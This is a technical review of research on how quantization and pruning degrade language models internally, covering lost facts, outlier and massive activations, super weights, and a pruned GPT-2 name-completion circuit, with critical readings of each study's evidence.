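*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the group that measured the gains above, followed individual facts through quantized models. It used GPTQ to quantize Llama-3.1-8B and three other models of similar size from the Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. The facts came from Pararel, a collection of statements with fixed templates such as "The capital of [X] is", and covered 39 kinds of relation. Llama answered 7,777 of them correctly at 16 bits. Of those, it still answered 5,661 correctly at 4 bits (the robust facts) and got 2,116 wrong (the lost facts).

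That is a loss of 27%, which is surprising for a setting that most people consider safe. The figure doesn't count any facts that the 4-bit model newly got right, so the net loss is probably smaller. The other three models lost about 12% each. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model that lost 27% fell only from 63.42% to 61.44%.

Zhou and colleagues propose that models fail differently at 4 and 2 bits. The typical failure at 4 bits is what they call signal degradation, in which the model still performs the right computation but less precisely. At 2 bits it is usually computation collapse, in which the model's components stop working.

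When the 4-bit model gets a fact wrong, the right answer is usually still among its top five candidates. In the 2-bit model, the right answer falls to a rank in the thousands, and the model produces common tokens such as "the" or a full stop. The logit lens, which reads out a prediction at each layer, shows that on these facts the right answer still gains probability in the middle and late layers of the 4-bit model, though less than in the original, before another token overtakes it. In the 2-bit model, its probability stays near zero in every layer.

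Patching tests whether the later layers still work. Zhou and colleagues copied the original model's residual stream into the quantized model, one layer and one token at a time. In the 4-bit model, this helped most at an early layer, on the last token of the subject ("France" in a question about the capital of France). Patching there made the right answer much more likely, so the remaining 4-bit layers could still use a clean state. The same patch did not help the 2-bit model.

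They also set states to zero to find out which ones each model depended on. The 4-bit model depended on the same tokens and layers as the original, while the 2-bit model showed no clear pattern. The 2-bit result is weak evidence, though, because the probability of the right answer was already near zero and could barely fall further.

The 2-bit model's attention was spread thinly across many tokens and often went to different tokens than in the original. Llama's MLP layers contain a gate matrix that computes one number per neuron, and the sign of that number largely determines whether the neuron is active. At 2 bits, more than 30% of the signs were wrong, while random signs would be wrong 50% of the time. Of the 1% of neurons that were most active in the original, fewer than one in five were also among the most active in the 2-bit model. The cosine similarity between the MLP outputs and the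 original's was near zero at 2 bits, whereas at 4 bits it was about 0.8, even on lost facts.

Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap between the 50 main directions of the error and the 50 main directions of the original activations, a result that needs careful interpretation. The overlap was about 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.8 at 2 bits. They conclude that 4-bit error resembles random noise, while 2-bit error interferes directly with the signal.

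But an overlap of 0.3 is about 25 times what random directions would give. Llama's stream has 4,096 dimensions, so two random sets of 50 directions would have an overlap of about 50/4,096, or 0.012. The 0.8 is partly arithmetic, because the error is the quantized state minus the original one. If the quantized state no longer contains the signal, the error contains the whole signal with a minus sign. A model whose activations were all zero would score 1. So 0.8 confirms that the signal is gone, but doesn't show that 2-bit rounding affects the signal more than the rest of the state.

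The group's later study points to a simpler cause, the size of the errors. It measured errors where they first enter, by feeding clean inputs to each rounded matrix. Between 8 and 2 bits, GPTQ's weight errors grew steadily, while their alignment with the activations barely changed. At 2 bits, the symmetric grid has only the values −0.70, 0 and 0.70, so the four weights from the first section, 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, become 0.70, 0, 0 and 0. GPTQ uses a more sophisticated rounding method, but it has just as few values to choose from.

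### Where the damage begins

To find out how quickly 2-bit damage sets in, Zhou and colleagues quantized Llama from the first layer upwards and left all later layers at 16 bits:

| Layers at 2 bits | Robust facts answered correctly (%) | Lost facts answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 65.47 | 15.03 |
| 0 and 1 | 41.65 | 5.29 |
| 0 to 2 | 24.66 | 2.50 |
| 0 to 3 | 10.72 | 1.04 |
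| 0 to 5 | 2.51 | 0.38 |

Damaging two of the 32 layers was enough to make the model get most of the robust facts wrong, even with the other layers intact. Zhou and colleagues call this damage instantaneous, but the first four rows with damage look more like a steep decline, with each additional damaged layer removing between a third and just over half of the remaining correct answers.

The reverse experiment kept the early layers at 4 or 8 bits and the later ones at 2. The state stayed close to the original until the first 2-bit layer, where the similarity collapsed, so the later layers fail at 2 bits even on good inputs.

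At 4 bits, the pattern depended on the model family. Llama and Mistral lost most of their accuracy when only the first few layers were quantized, while Qwen3 and Gemma 2 declined evenly with depth. The families also differed in which matrices were fragile. This table gives accuracy on each model's lost facts when only one kind of matrix is at 4 bits:

| Only this part at 4 bits | Llama | Mistral | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
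|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | 89.70 | 89.94 | 71.03 | 76.10 |
| Value matrix | 54.44 | 65.68 | 69.01 | 61.11 |
| Attention output matrix | 88.61 | 89.74 | 78.87 | 81.78 |
| MLP gate and input matrices | 70.65 | 86.59 | 63.58 | 50.65 |
| MLP output matrix | 49.57 | 45.76 | 64.19 | 70.03 |

In Llama and Mistral, rounding the matrices that determine where attention goes did little harm. The value matrix and the MLP output matrix, which affect the content a layer adds to the stream, were much more sensitive. In Qwen3, no matrix was clearly more sensitive than the others. No single entry comes close to zero, so many of these facts fail only when errors from several parts combine.

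*The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) independently supports some of this. The study used plain rounding to reduce nine models to 4 bits, then raised one layer at a time to 8 bits and measured how much accuracy returned on 22 tasks. In all three Llama 3 models, raising layer 1, the second from the bottom, restored the most accuracy, which fits the early bottleneck. In Mistral, raising the last layer restored the most. Qwen3-8B, which had declined evenly in the other study, recovered essentially all of its loss from just three layers. The two studies used different rounding methods and tasks, so these locations are probably not fixed properties of the models.

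In eight of the nine models, the damage was spread across many layers, and recovering 75% of the loss meant restoring roughly half of them. Activation patching didn't reveal which layers to restore, because a layer can be essential to the computation and still tolerate rounding well. It singled out the first and last MLP layers, but raising both to 8 bits recovered at most 13% of the loss in six models.

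### Do facts disappear in the last layers?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, seem to locate the damage at the opposite end of the network. They tested Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, quantized to 4 and 8 bits with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes, on 9,696 factual queries. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer. These contributions fell most in the final two layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but in Llama 3 they fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose at the end.

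Wang and colleagues conclude that quantization mainly affects the last layers, but their method only shows where the right answer loses support. The error may have started much earlier. If the early layers pass on a less accurate representation of "France", the late neurons that promote "Paris" will contribute less even if their own weights have no rounding error. This is consistent with the early damage that Zhou and colleagues found in Llama. Patching, which Wang and colleagues did not try, would help determine whether the error starts in the early or late layers.

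The accuracy figures mostly fit the idea that a model loses its weakly held answers first. All the 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B still named every capital city correctly, but their accuracy on questions about people's mothers fell from 39% to between 32% and 34%. Most 4-bit versions of the three models lost between 2.5 and 6 percentage points of accuracy overall.

The main exception is Qwen2.5-14B with 4-bit GPTQ, which fell from 73.08% to 25.20%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that quantization causes only modest losses. It may not reflect lost knowledge, because the same compressed model scored 23.29% on two-step factual questions, just below the original's 24.72%. A faulty model file or sensitivity to the prompt format could explain why one score fell so much more than the other.

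The biggest gain, Llama 3's rise from 4.45% to 20.94% on the two-step questions after GPTQ, looks just as suspicious. Wang and colleagues suggest that quantization noise sometimes helps, but a nearly fivefold improvement more likely comes from some other difference between the two downloaded models.

### Can the lost answers come back?

If a 4-bit model still computes roughly the right thing, a modest repair should bring back many of its lost facts. Zhou and colleagues tried a two-step repair. They first protected the most sensitive weights. In Llama and Mistral, they kept the first two layers at 8 bits, which raised the average to 4.25 bits per weight. In Qwen3 and Gemma 2, they protected scattered weights from the parts with the most extreme values, which brought the average to 4.1 bits. They then found the layer at which the logit lens gave the most confident prediction and amplified that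 layer's logits to keep later layers from overriding the answer.

| Model | Facts lost at 4 bits | Recovered by protection (%) | Recovered by both steps (%) | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,116 | 67.91 | 75.19 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 507 | 66.86 | 81.26 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 497 | 40.24 | 79.88 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 774 | 33.85 | 64.08 | 2 |

These numbers look better than they are because Zhou and colleagues chose only facts that the plain 4-bit model gets wrong, so its score can only go up. Many were probably near-ties between the right answer and a wrong one, and any change of similar size would make some of them right again.

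AWQ without repair serves as a rough control. It recovered 28.17% of Llama's lost facts at 4 bits and 18.01% at 3 bits just by rounding differently. Protection recovered 67.91%, so its real effect for Llama is perhaps 40 points. The other models have no such control, and much of Gemma's 33.85% might be due to selection.

The results for the second step are harder to interpret. The amplification factor ranges from 2 to 9, and if Zhou and colleagues tuned it on the same facts they used for scoring, the final scores are somewhat inflated. They also report the repair only for lost facts. Amplifying a middle layer could easily spoil some of the robust ones, which would reduce the net gain. Amplification might also improve factual recall in the original model, so it would help to test it on that model's mistakes.

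Protection also uses memory, so it should be compared with other uses of the same memory. Hu and Ramachandran made such a comparison with about 0.15 extra bits per weight. Giving every group of 128 weights its own step recovered 33–79% of the accuracy lost to plain rounding, while giving the extra bits to the best whole layers recovered only 3–55%. The repaired GPTQ models already used groups of 128, so this result doesn't count against the repair, but even smaller groups might have done as well.

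At 2 bits, neither protection nor EoRA, a method that adds small correction matrices, restored the facts. This is the best evidence that the two failures differ in a way that matters in practice, but it doesn't show that every 2-bit model can't be repaired. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, note that some more elaborate methods remain competitive at about 2 bits. Zhou and colleagues also say that their two failure modes aren't tied to particular bit-widths.

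### Is collapse really a different kind of failure?

Some theory suggests that a change does occur somewhere below 3 bits. Malinovskii and colleagues showed that for small errors, each layer adds its own share to the loss in perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}_{\text{quantized}} \approx \text{perplexity}_{\text{original}} + \sum_l \alpha_l\, t_l^2$$

$t_l$ is the size of layer $l$'s weight error relative to its weights, and $\alpha_l$ is a constant for that layer that does not depend on the rounding method. The errors are squared because training has brought the model close to a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero and the effect of a small error depends only on the curvature. On Llama 3.1 8B, the formula predicted perplexity well between 8 and 3 bits but failed below 3 bits.

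This is consistent with a new regime at 2 bits, but also with a single process that gets worse, because any approximation for small errors fails once the errors are large. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) also warns that at very low precision, the method with the smaller error in a single layer can have the worse perplexity in the full model.

The boundary is even less clear at 3 bits. In Zhou and colleagues' later study, Qwen3-8B kept between 37.9% and 91.2% of its above-chance score, depending on the rounding method. The type of failure also doesn't show how severe the damage is. At 3 bits, Llama's score on the school maths problems of GSM8K fell from 56.79% to 10.16%, although its internal states showed the milder kind of failure, with their main directions partly recovering in the deeper layers. This could be because a multi-step solution gives small errors many chances to change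 a token.

Results for individual facts also suggest a continuum. When only layer 0 was at 2 bits, the model still answered 65% of the robust facts correctly, but only 15% of those that 4-bit rounding had lost. The same weak facts fail first in both cases. A plausible reading is that there are two recognisable states with no sharp line between them, because error grows continuously as precision falls, until gates flip and attention scatters so widely that no later layer can recover the signal.

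Most of the evidence for those states comes from factual prompts that a model can complete with a single token. Zhou and colleagues repeated some measurements on MMLU and GSM8K, where the 2-bit model again had scattered attention and often produced long, repetitive output, but they didn't test patching or repair on those benchmarks. They also rounded only the weights.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found that rounding activations to 6 bits can do a different sort of damage. Random noise of the same size reproduced only about half of the harm to a model's ability to continue patterns from earlier in the text. Much of the rounding error came from small activations that were set to zero. On one of the two models, deleting those values alone harmed retrieval at least as much as the full rounding error did.

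## Why do a few weights and activations matter so much?

One outlier can make rounding less accurate for every other value that shares its step. If we add a fifth weight of 7.0 to the four from the first section (0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04), the 4-bit step grows from 0.1 to 1, and the four original weights round to 1, 0, 0 and 0. With all inputs equal to 1, their combined contribution rises from 0.55 to 1.

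Weights can be split into groups of 128, each with its own step, so an outlier reduces precision only within its group. Activations are harder to divide up. A chip that multiplies 8-bit integers normally adds up the products for a whole vector before converting the total back, so all entries of a token's vector share one step. Each token can have its own step, but that doesn't help if every token's vector contains an outlier.

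*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found that this is roughly what happens in larger models. The paper defines an outlier feature as a dimension with a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. ("Feature" here means one entry of the vector, though elsewhere in interpretability it means a recognisable concept.) In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outliers, all in the same six dimensions.

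When Dettmers and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of a 13-billion-weight model to 8 bits, its perplexity rose from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than that of a model a tenth its size at 8 bits. Using a separate step size for each token and each column of weights lowered it only to 16.48. Perplexity returned to 12.45 when they also kept the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, at 16 bits, which is good evidence that the outliers caused the loss.

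The models also need these dimensions. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

### Spreading the outliers out

Handling some dimensions at 16 bits slows the computation, so later methods change the numbers before rounding them. AWQ, for example, shrinks the outlier dimensions and enlarges the matching weights, but *QServe* (2024) points out that this makes the weights harder to round.

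The other option is rotation. If $Q$ is a rotation matrix, then

$$(xQ)(Q^{\top}W) = xW$$

so the layer's output doesn't change, but each entry of $xQ$ is a mixture of all the entries of $x$. For example, one suitable rotation turns (10, 0.4, 0.2, −0.2) into (5.2, 5.0, 5.2, 4.6). At 4 bits, rounding the first vector sets all three small entries to zero, an error of length 0.49. Rounding the second and rotating back gives an error of length 0.25. The benefit grows with the number of dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a rotation can spread a lone outlier of 64 into entries of size 1. Much of the rotation can also be merged into the weights of earlier layers beforehand, so it costs little when the model runs.

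### Massive activations and spare attention

Outlier features are large for many tokens, but *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a rarer and more extreme kind of outlier. When LLaMA2-7B read a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in one layer's output were massive. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These massive activations always occurred in the same two dimensions, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Neither dimension was among the model's ten outlier features.

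Setting the four activations to zero at the layer where they first appeared made perplexity infinite and lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their average values left perplexity at its original 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore needs these activations to be large, but they contain almost no information about the particular text.

Models seem to use massive activations mainly in attention. A head's attention proportions must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose nine ordinary tokens all score −3. On their own, they would each get 11% of the attention, and the head would copy an average of nine irrelevant tokens. If a tenth token scores +1, it gets 86% of the attention. In LLaMA2-7B, tokens with massive activations play this role, with slightly positive scores where most others are negative. Researchers call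 them attention sinks. A head copies nearly the same values from them for every token and every text, which amounts to adding a constant.

To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head, so that the head could put its spare attention there. The model performed as well as a standard one and had no massive activations. In a standard model, removing a massive activation probably forces attention back onto ordinary tokens in every later layer.

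Massive activations also cause large rounding errors. If all tokens in LLaMA2-7B's stream shared a single 8-bit step, that step would be about 20, and all but about 100 of the 40,000 activations would round to zero. Using a separate step for each token confines most of this error to the few tokens that act as sinks. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Gemma 3 became infinite even in float16, an ordinary 16-bit format, because they exceeded its maximum of about 65,500.

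### Single weights that break a model

Massive activations appear abruptly, within one layer, and the design of the MLP helps explain why. In most recent models it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

The gate matrix and the up-projection each produce one number per neuron. The layer applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the gate's number and multiplies the result by the up-projection's number, and the down-projection writes the products to the residual stream. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to a single entry of the input to one such layer. When that entry is extreme enough, both factors grow in proportion to it, so their product grows with its square. A few columns of the down-projection then dominate the output, and these columns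 have their largest values in the massive dimensions.

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that deleting a single weight in such a column can raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. According to Apple, where the researchers worked, deleting thousands of Llama-7B's other outlier weights, including larger ones, did only slight damage. Without its super weight, the model mostly predicts common words such as "the".

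The published coordinates connect this result to the previous one. The super weight of LLaMA2-7B writes to dimension 2533 in the second layer, and that is one of the two dimensions where Sun and colleagues found massive activations from that layer onwards. In LLaMA2-13B, too, the super weight writes to a massive dimension. (Some mixture-of-experts models even have a few whole experts that play a similarly pivotal role, according to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*.)

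In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletions in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, deleting the two largest weights had no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but their experiment can't show this because they chose the weights to delete in the unaffected models by size, whereas Yu and colleagues look for weights that cause spikes in the activations. The search by size probably missed the right weights, since one of the unaffected models was Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, which did collapse.

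### Fragile is not the same as explanatory

A 4-bit model can get thousands of facts wrong even when its super weight is almost intact, so damaged super weights don't necessarily explain why compressed models fail. Rounding a weight is very different from deleting it. Under symmetric rounding, the largest weight in a group has no error, and every other weight in the group is off by at most half a step.

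Yu and colleagues' compression method clips outlier weights but keeps the super weight at its original value. Clipping narrows the grid, which makes rounding more precise for the other weights. With this change, plain rounding works with much larger groups of weights.

A super weight also explains little about any particular answer. It supports an activation that is nearly the same whether the question is about France or Italy, and removing it damages the model's answers on every subject. Subramanian and colleagues found that training super weights is also a poor way to adjust the model. Training only 4,096 super-weight candidates lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 60.65% to 26.30%, about the level of guessing, while training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64.18% in a single run.

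We should attribute a compressed model's errors to a component only if we can show that compression disturbs it and that restoring it recovers the lost performance. Ideally, restoring something else of the same size should help less.

### Why some texts suffer more than others

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, come fairly close to this standard. They quantized four models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, to 3 or 4 bits and measured how much worse the models then predicted each of 10,000 web documents. The quantization methods included GPTQ, AWQ, NormalFloat (a format with unevenly spaced grid points) and a method that retrains the model. All of them left the activations at 16 bits.

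The methods mostly failed on the same documents. Across 50 pairs of methods, the errors had an average correlation of 0.82, so the original model and the text determine much of the damage, whichever rounding method is used. These documents covered a wide range of topics and looked ordinary.

The worst-affected documents had the smallest residual streams in the original model. With 3-bit methods, the correlation between the size of the final stream and the error averaged −0.66 to −0.80, depending on the model. These documents also had fewer outliers in the stream, which seems to contradict the findings above.

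Chang and colleagues explain this with the RMSNorm step before each MLP. RMSNorm's learned constants are often smallest for the dimensions with the largest outliers. Suppose the constant is 0.1 for the first entry of a vector and 1 for the others. RMSNorm then changes the length of (10, 1, 1, 1) from about 10.1 to 0.39, and the length of (2, 1, 1, 1) from about 2.6 to 1.32. The first vector ends up smaller because its outlier increases the root mean square, by which RMSNorm divides every entry, and the small constant then shrinks the outlier itself. The second vector ends up larger, so it amplifies errors in the weights more. The activations stay at 16 bits, so the outlier doesn't widen the steps of a quantization grid.

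This part of the account rests on correlations, which the predictability of the text might confound, because the probability a model gives the right token can fall further from 0.9 than from 0.01. In Llama3-70B, 3-bit AWQ did increase loss more on the documents that were easiest to predict (by 0.67 on average) than on the hardest (by 0.14).

The patching experiments are stronger. Chang and colleagues ran the 3-bit models on the worst-affected tenth of the documents and copied in activations from the original model throughout the upper half of the layers:

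| Activations copied from the original | Llama3-8B, NormalFloat (perplexity) | Mistral-12B, AWQ (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.02 | 8.67 |
| Attention outputs | 9.49 | 7.61 |
| Up-projection outputs | 10.48 | 12.49 |
| Gate outputs | 6.43 | 6.13 |
| Whole MLP outputs | 5.92 | 6.05 |
| (Original model) | 5.62 | 5.60 |

The recovery from replacing the whole MLP output is unsurprising, because the replacement overwrites a large part of the computation. Comparing the gate with the up-projection is more informative, because both have the same number of outputs. Correct gate values removed most of the damage, while correct up-projection values helped little or made it worse.

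But the gates fail mainly because of errors already present in their inputs, not errors in their own weights. In the same Llama model, restoring all the gate weights to 16 bits left perplexity at 10.45, while giving the gates clean inputs lowered it to 6.53. Keeping the last seven of Mistral's 40 layers at 16 bits only reduced perplexity from 8.67 to 8.05. These results fit the finding that inherited error dominates at every depth.

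### The last layer of reasoning models

Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, looked for the weights that matter most in models that write out long reasoning. Their main example was an 8-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger model R1. In 120 of the Llama model's answers, GPT-4o marked passages where the model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or added knowledge.

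For every weight matrix, the researchers took the average output on such passages and subtracted the average over whole answers. The result, rescaled, is a direction $\tilde u$ associated with the behaviour. They then estimated how strongly a push in that direction would affect the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the marked passages:

$$I \approx \Big|\,\text{average of } \tilde u^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\Big|$$

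where $a$ is the matrix's output. This uses gradients to approximate activation patching, so it is much cheaper than intervening on every matrix.

The last layer's up-projection had the highest score. To check the result, Zhang and colleagues rounded one matrix at a time to 3 bits and measured average accuracy on competition maths, logic and scheduling puzzles. Rounding the last layer's up-projection, which holds only 0.7% of the weights, lowered average accuracy from 65.2% to 48.9%. But rounding the first layer's up-projection, which had the lowest score of the 32, lowered it almost as far, to 50.5%, and lowered accuracy on the maths questions even more than rounding the last layer's did.

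Zhang and colleagues attribute the exception to chance, and rounding the same two matrices to 4 or 5 bits did hurt maths performance more in the last layer. Alternatively, the score may not capture how errors grow through the network, which would matter most for the first layer.

They also compared the scores before and after quantization and concluded that current methods compress the last layer and the gate matrices too heavily. Keeping the last layer's MLP, about 2% of all weights, at 16 bits raised the average accuracy of a 3-bit AWQ model from 46.0% to 52.57%. This gain, reported as 6.57% in the paper's abstract, recovers about a third of the accuracy lost to quantization. On the 30 maths questions, the model got two more answers right.

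The test covered one model and had no control in which another 2% of the weights stayed at 16 bits. Hu and Ramachandran's results suggest that smaller rounding groups might use the extra memory better. The advice on gates also seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that restoring gate weights hardly helps, although they studied different models and measured perplexity.

The last up-projection did not stand out this way in the base Llama model, before DeepSeek's training, but it ranked at or near the top in two other models trained on the output of larger reasoning models. Its importance therefore seems to come from this kind of training and not simply from its position next to the output.

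### Are outliers inevitable?

Dettmers and colleagues found that outliers spread to every layer at around 6.7 billion weights, which made them look like a consequence of size. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training models with the same architecture but different training settings. In models with 6 billion weights, strong weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, reduced the performance lost to 8-bit rounding from 1.36% to 0.09%. Limiting the size of training updates also helped. Models trained in float16 lost more performance when rounded than models trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range.

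With the best settings, a 52-billion-weight model's performance changed by less than 0.3% on average at 8 bits, even with rounded activations. OPT-66B, a model of similar size from Meta, lost about 42% on three of the same tasks. Size alone therefore doesn't cause the problem. But weak weight decay and float16 led to losses of less than 2% in the controlled experiments, so they don't fully explain OPT's loss either.

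Architecture matters too, as the GPT-2 experiment with extra keys and values had suggested. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) tested a modified transformer block in a model with 7 billion weights. The modified design kept kurtosis, a measure of how strongly a few extreme values dominate, below 10 throughout training and matched the standard design's training loss.

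Ahmadian and colleagues also tried to predict sensitivity to rounding by counting outlier dimensions. None of their models had any when they used the original threshold of 6, and when they adjusted the threshold, the count had no clear relationship to sensitivity. The spread of the learned constants in the normalization step looked more promising, since it was twice as large in the float16 model as in the bfloat16 one. But in OPT-6B, the most sensitive of the similar-sized models they compared, those constants are all exactly 1, so their spread can't explain its sensitivity.

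## How does pruning break a computation inside the model?

Quantization changes almost every weight a little, whereas pruning deletes some parts of a model and leaves the rest unchanged. When researchers already know which parts carry out a task, they can check which step has failed. They can do this for the name-completing circuit mentioned in the first section, which is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million weights and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

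The task is to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2 scores the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56 logits.

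### How GPT-2 picks the name

Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 heads of seven types. Together, these heads find the name that occurs twice, rule it out and copy the other one.

| Type of head | What it does in the example | Direct contribution (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Records on "went" that the word before it was "John" | −0.045 |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", finds the first one and passes on its position | −0.037 |
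| Induction | Does the same, using the record on "went" | −0.085 |
| S-inhibition | At the last word, uses that position to steer the name movers away from "John" | +0.384 |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises her score | +3.576 |
| Negative name mover | Attends to "Mary" and lowers her score | −2.094 |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if the name movers are missing | +0.427 |

The contributions come from Faumi and Sumanathilaka's *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*. They exclude indirect effects, so the first three types score about zero. It is unclear why a model would have heads that lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the penalty for being confidently wrong.

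The researchers tested the circuit by replacing the output of every other head with its average over sentences that contained three unrelated names. With only the 26 heads intact, the model kept 87% of the logit difference. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" should confuse it. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%.

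The account has gaps, though. Removing certain combinations of heads hurt the circuit's performance far more than the full model's, so the full model evidently has other ways to do the task. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, although GPT-2 can't do the task without those after the first.

### Removing heads and removing neurons

Faumi and Sumanathilaka made twelve pruned versions of GPT-2. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, and chose them either at random or by magnitude (the norm of a head's query weights or of a neuron's input weights). They didn't retrain the models afterwards. These are the results for eight of the versions on 300 sentences:

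| Removed | Accuracy (%) | Logit difference | Name movers' contribution | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 2.94 | 3.58 | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, by magnitude | 51.4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 23.4 |
| 50% of heads, by magnitude | 45.7 | −0.20 | 0 | 41.2 |
| 70% of heads, by magnitude | 47.9 | −0.11 | 0 | 83.8 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 36.4 | −0.71 | −0.32 | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons, by magnitude | 17.7 | −2.48 | −1.10 | 74.6 |
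| 50% of neurons, by magnitude | 33.7 | −1.32 | −0.39 | 262.3 |
| 70% of neurons, by magnitude | 42.2 | −0.69 | −0.16 | 18,934 |
| 30% of neurons, at random | 35.6 | −0.90 | −0.30 | 102.1 |

Removing half or more of the attention heads by magnitude produced an effect called zeroing. The name movers have small query weights, so magnitude pruning removed them early, along with the negative and backup name movers. The model could then barely tell the two names apart and scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

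Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude left the weights of all 26 heads intact but made the name movers attend more to the wrong name than to the right one. One of them gave 65% of its attention to "John" and 5% to "Mary". It could probably still copy a name, but it was copying from the wrong place. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this inversion, and argue that the missing neurons had supplied information the heads need to find the right name. Removing heads at random had a similar but milder effect, presumably because it deleted some of the early heads that the name movers depend on.

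Removing more neurons brought accuracy back up towards 50%, while perplexity rose to 18,934. Accuracy rose only because the model's internal states had become so degraded that the heads could no longer distinguish the names, and its answers went from consistently wrong to random.

### How much of this was hidden?

The inverted model has a lower perplexity (74.6) than the one that lost 30% of its heads at random (140.1), although it does much worse at the name task. Perplexity can therefore mislead, but this doesn't show that ordinary testing misses inversion. The inverted model chooses the right name only 17.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance, so anyone who ran the task would know that the model systematically prefers the wrong name, though not why. Its perplexity is also more than six times the original's, which would stop most people from using it.

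The reversed heads account for less than half of the error. In the inverted model, the name movers, negative name movers, backup name movers and S-inhibition heads together contribute about −1.05 of the total −2.48 logits. The rest must come from other components, such as the MLP layers or heads outside the circuit. The negative name movers now contribute about +0.48 logits, which favours "Mary", although Faumi and Sumanathilaka count their reversal as further harm. We would expect this contribution if these heads were working normally but attending to "John", whose score they would then lower.

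More seriously, the paper is inconsistent about which neurons were removed. Its methods section describes removing those with the smallest input weights, but its explanation of inversion depends on removing those with the largest. If the methods section is right, the explanation needs to change.

The damage may have been concentrated in a few layers. The magnitude rule ranked neurons across the whole model, whereas random removal took the same share from every layer. If small-weight neurons cluster in the early layers, a 30% cut could have removed most of an early MLP. The paper's data give some support for this. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original GPT-2 had a relative reconstruction error of 155.87 on layer 1 of the inverted model, compared with 0.44 on the original. After random removal of 30% of the neurons, the error was only 0.69. Where the two rules cut may therefore explain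 more of the difference between them than the size of the weights does.

It is also unclear which signal the name movers were missing. The S-inhibition heads are an obvious candidate, because they normally steer attention away from "John" and their direct contribution fell to 21% of its original value. Copying their outputs from the original model into the pruned one could show whether this makes the name movers attend to "Mary" again. Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched between different prompts within each model, which doesn't test this.

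Larger models may well fail differently. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) found small circuits for the same task in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The larger model generally tolerated at least as much pruning, which the paper attributes to redundancy. Retraining after pruning might also repair an inverted circuit. The random versions of GPT-2 all come from a single random seed.

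### A task that depends on neurons

Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the same twelve models on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) reports that the attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the starting year to the end of the sentence, where the MLP neurons in layers 8 to 11 do most of the comparing by raising the scores of later years.

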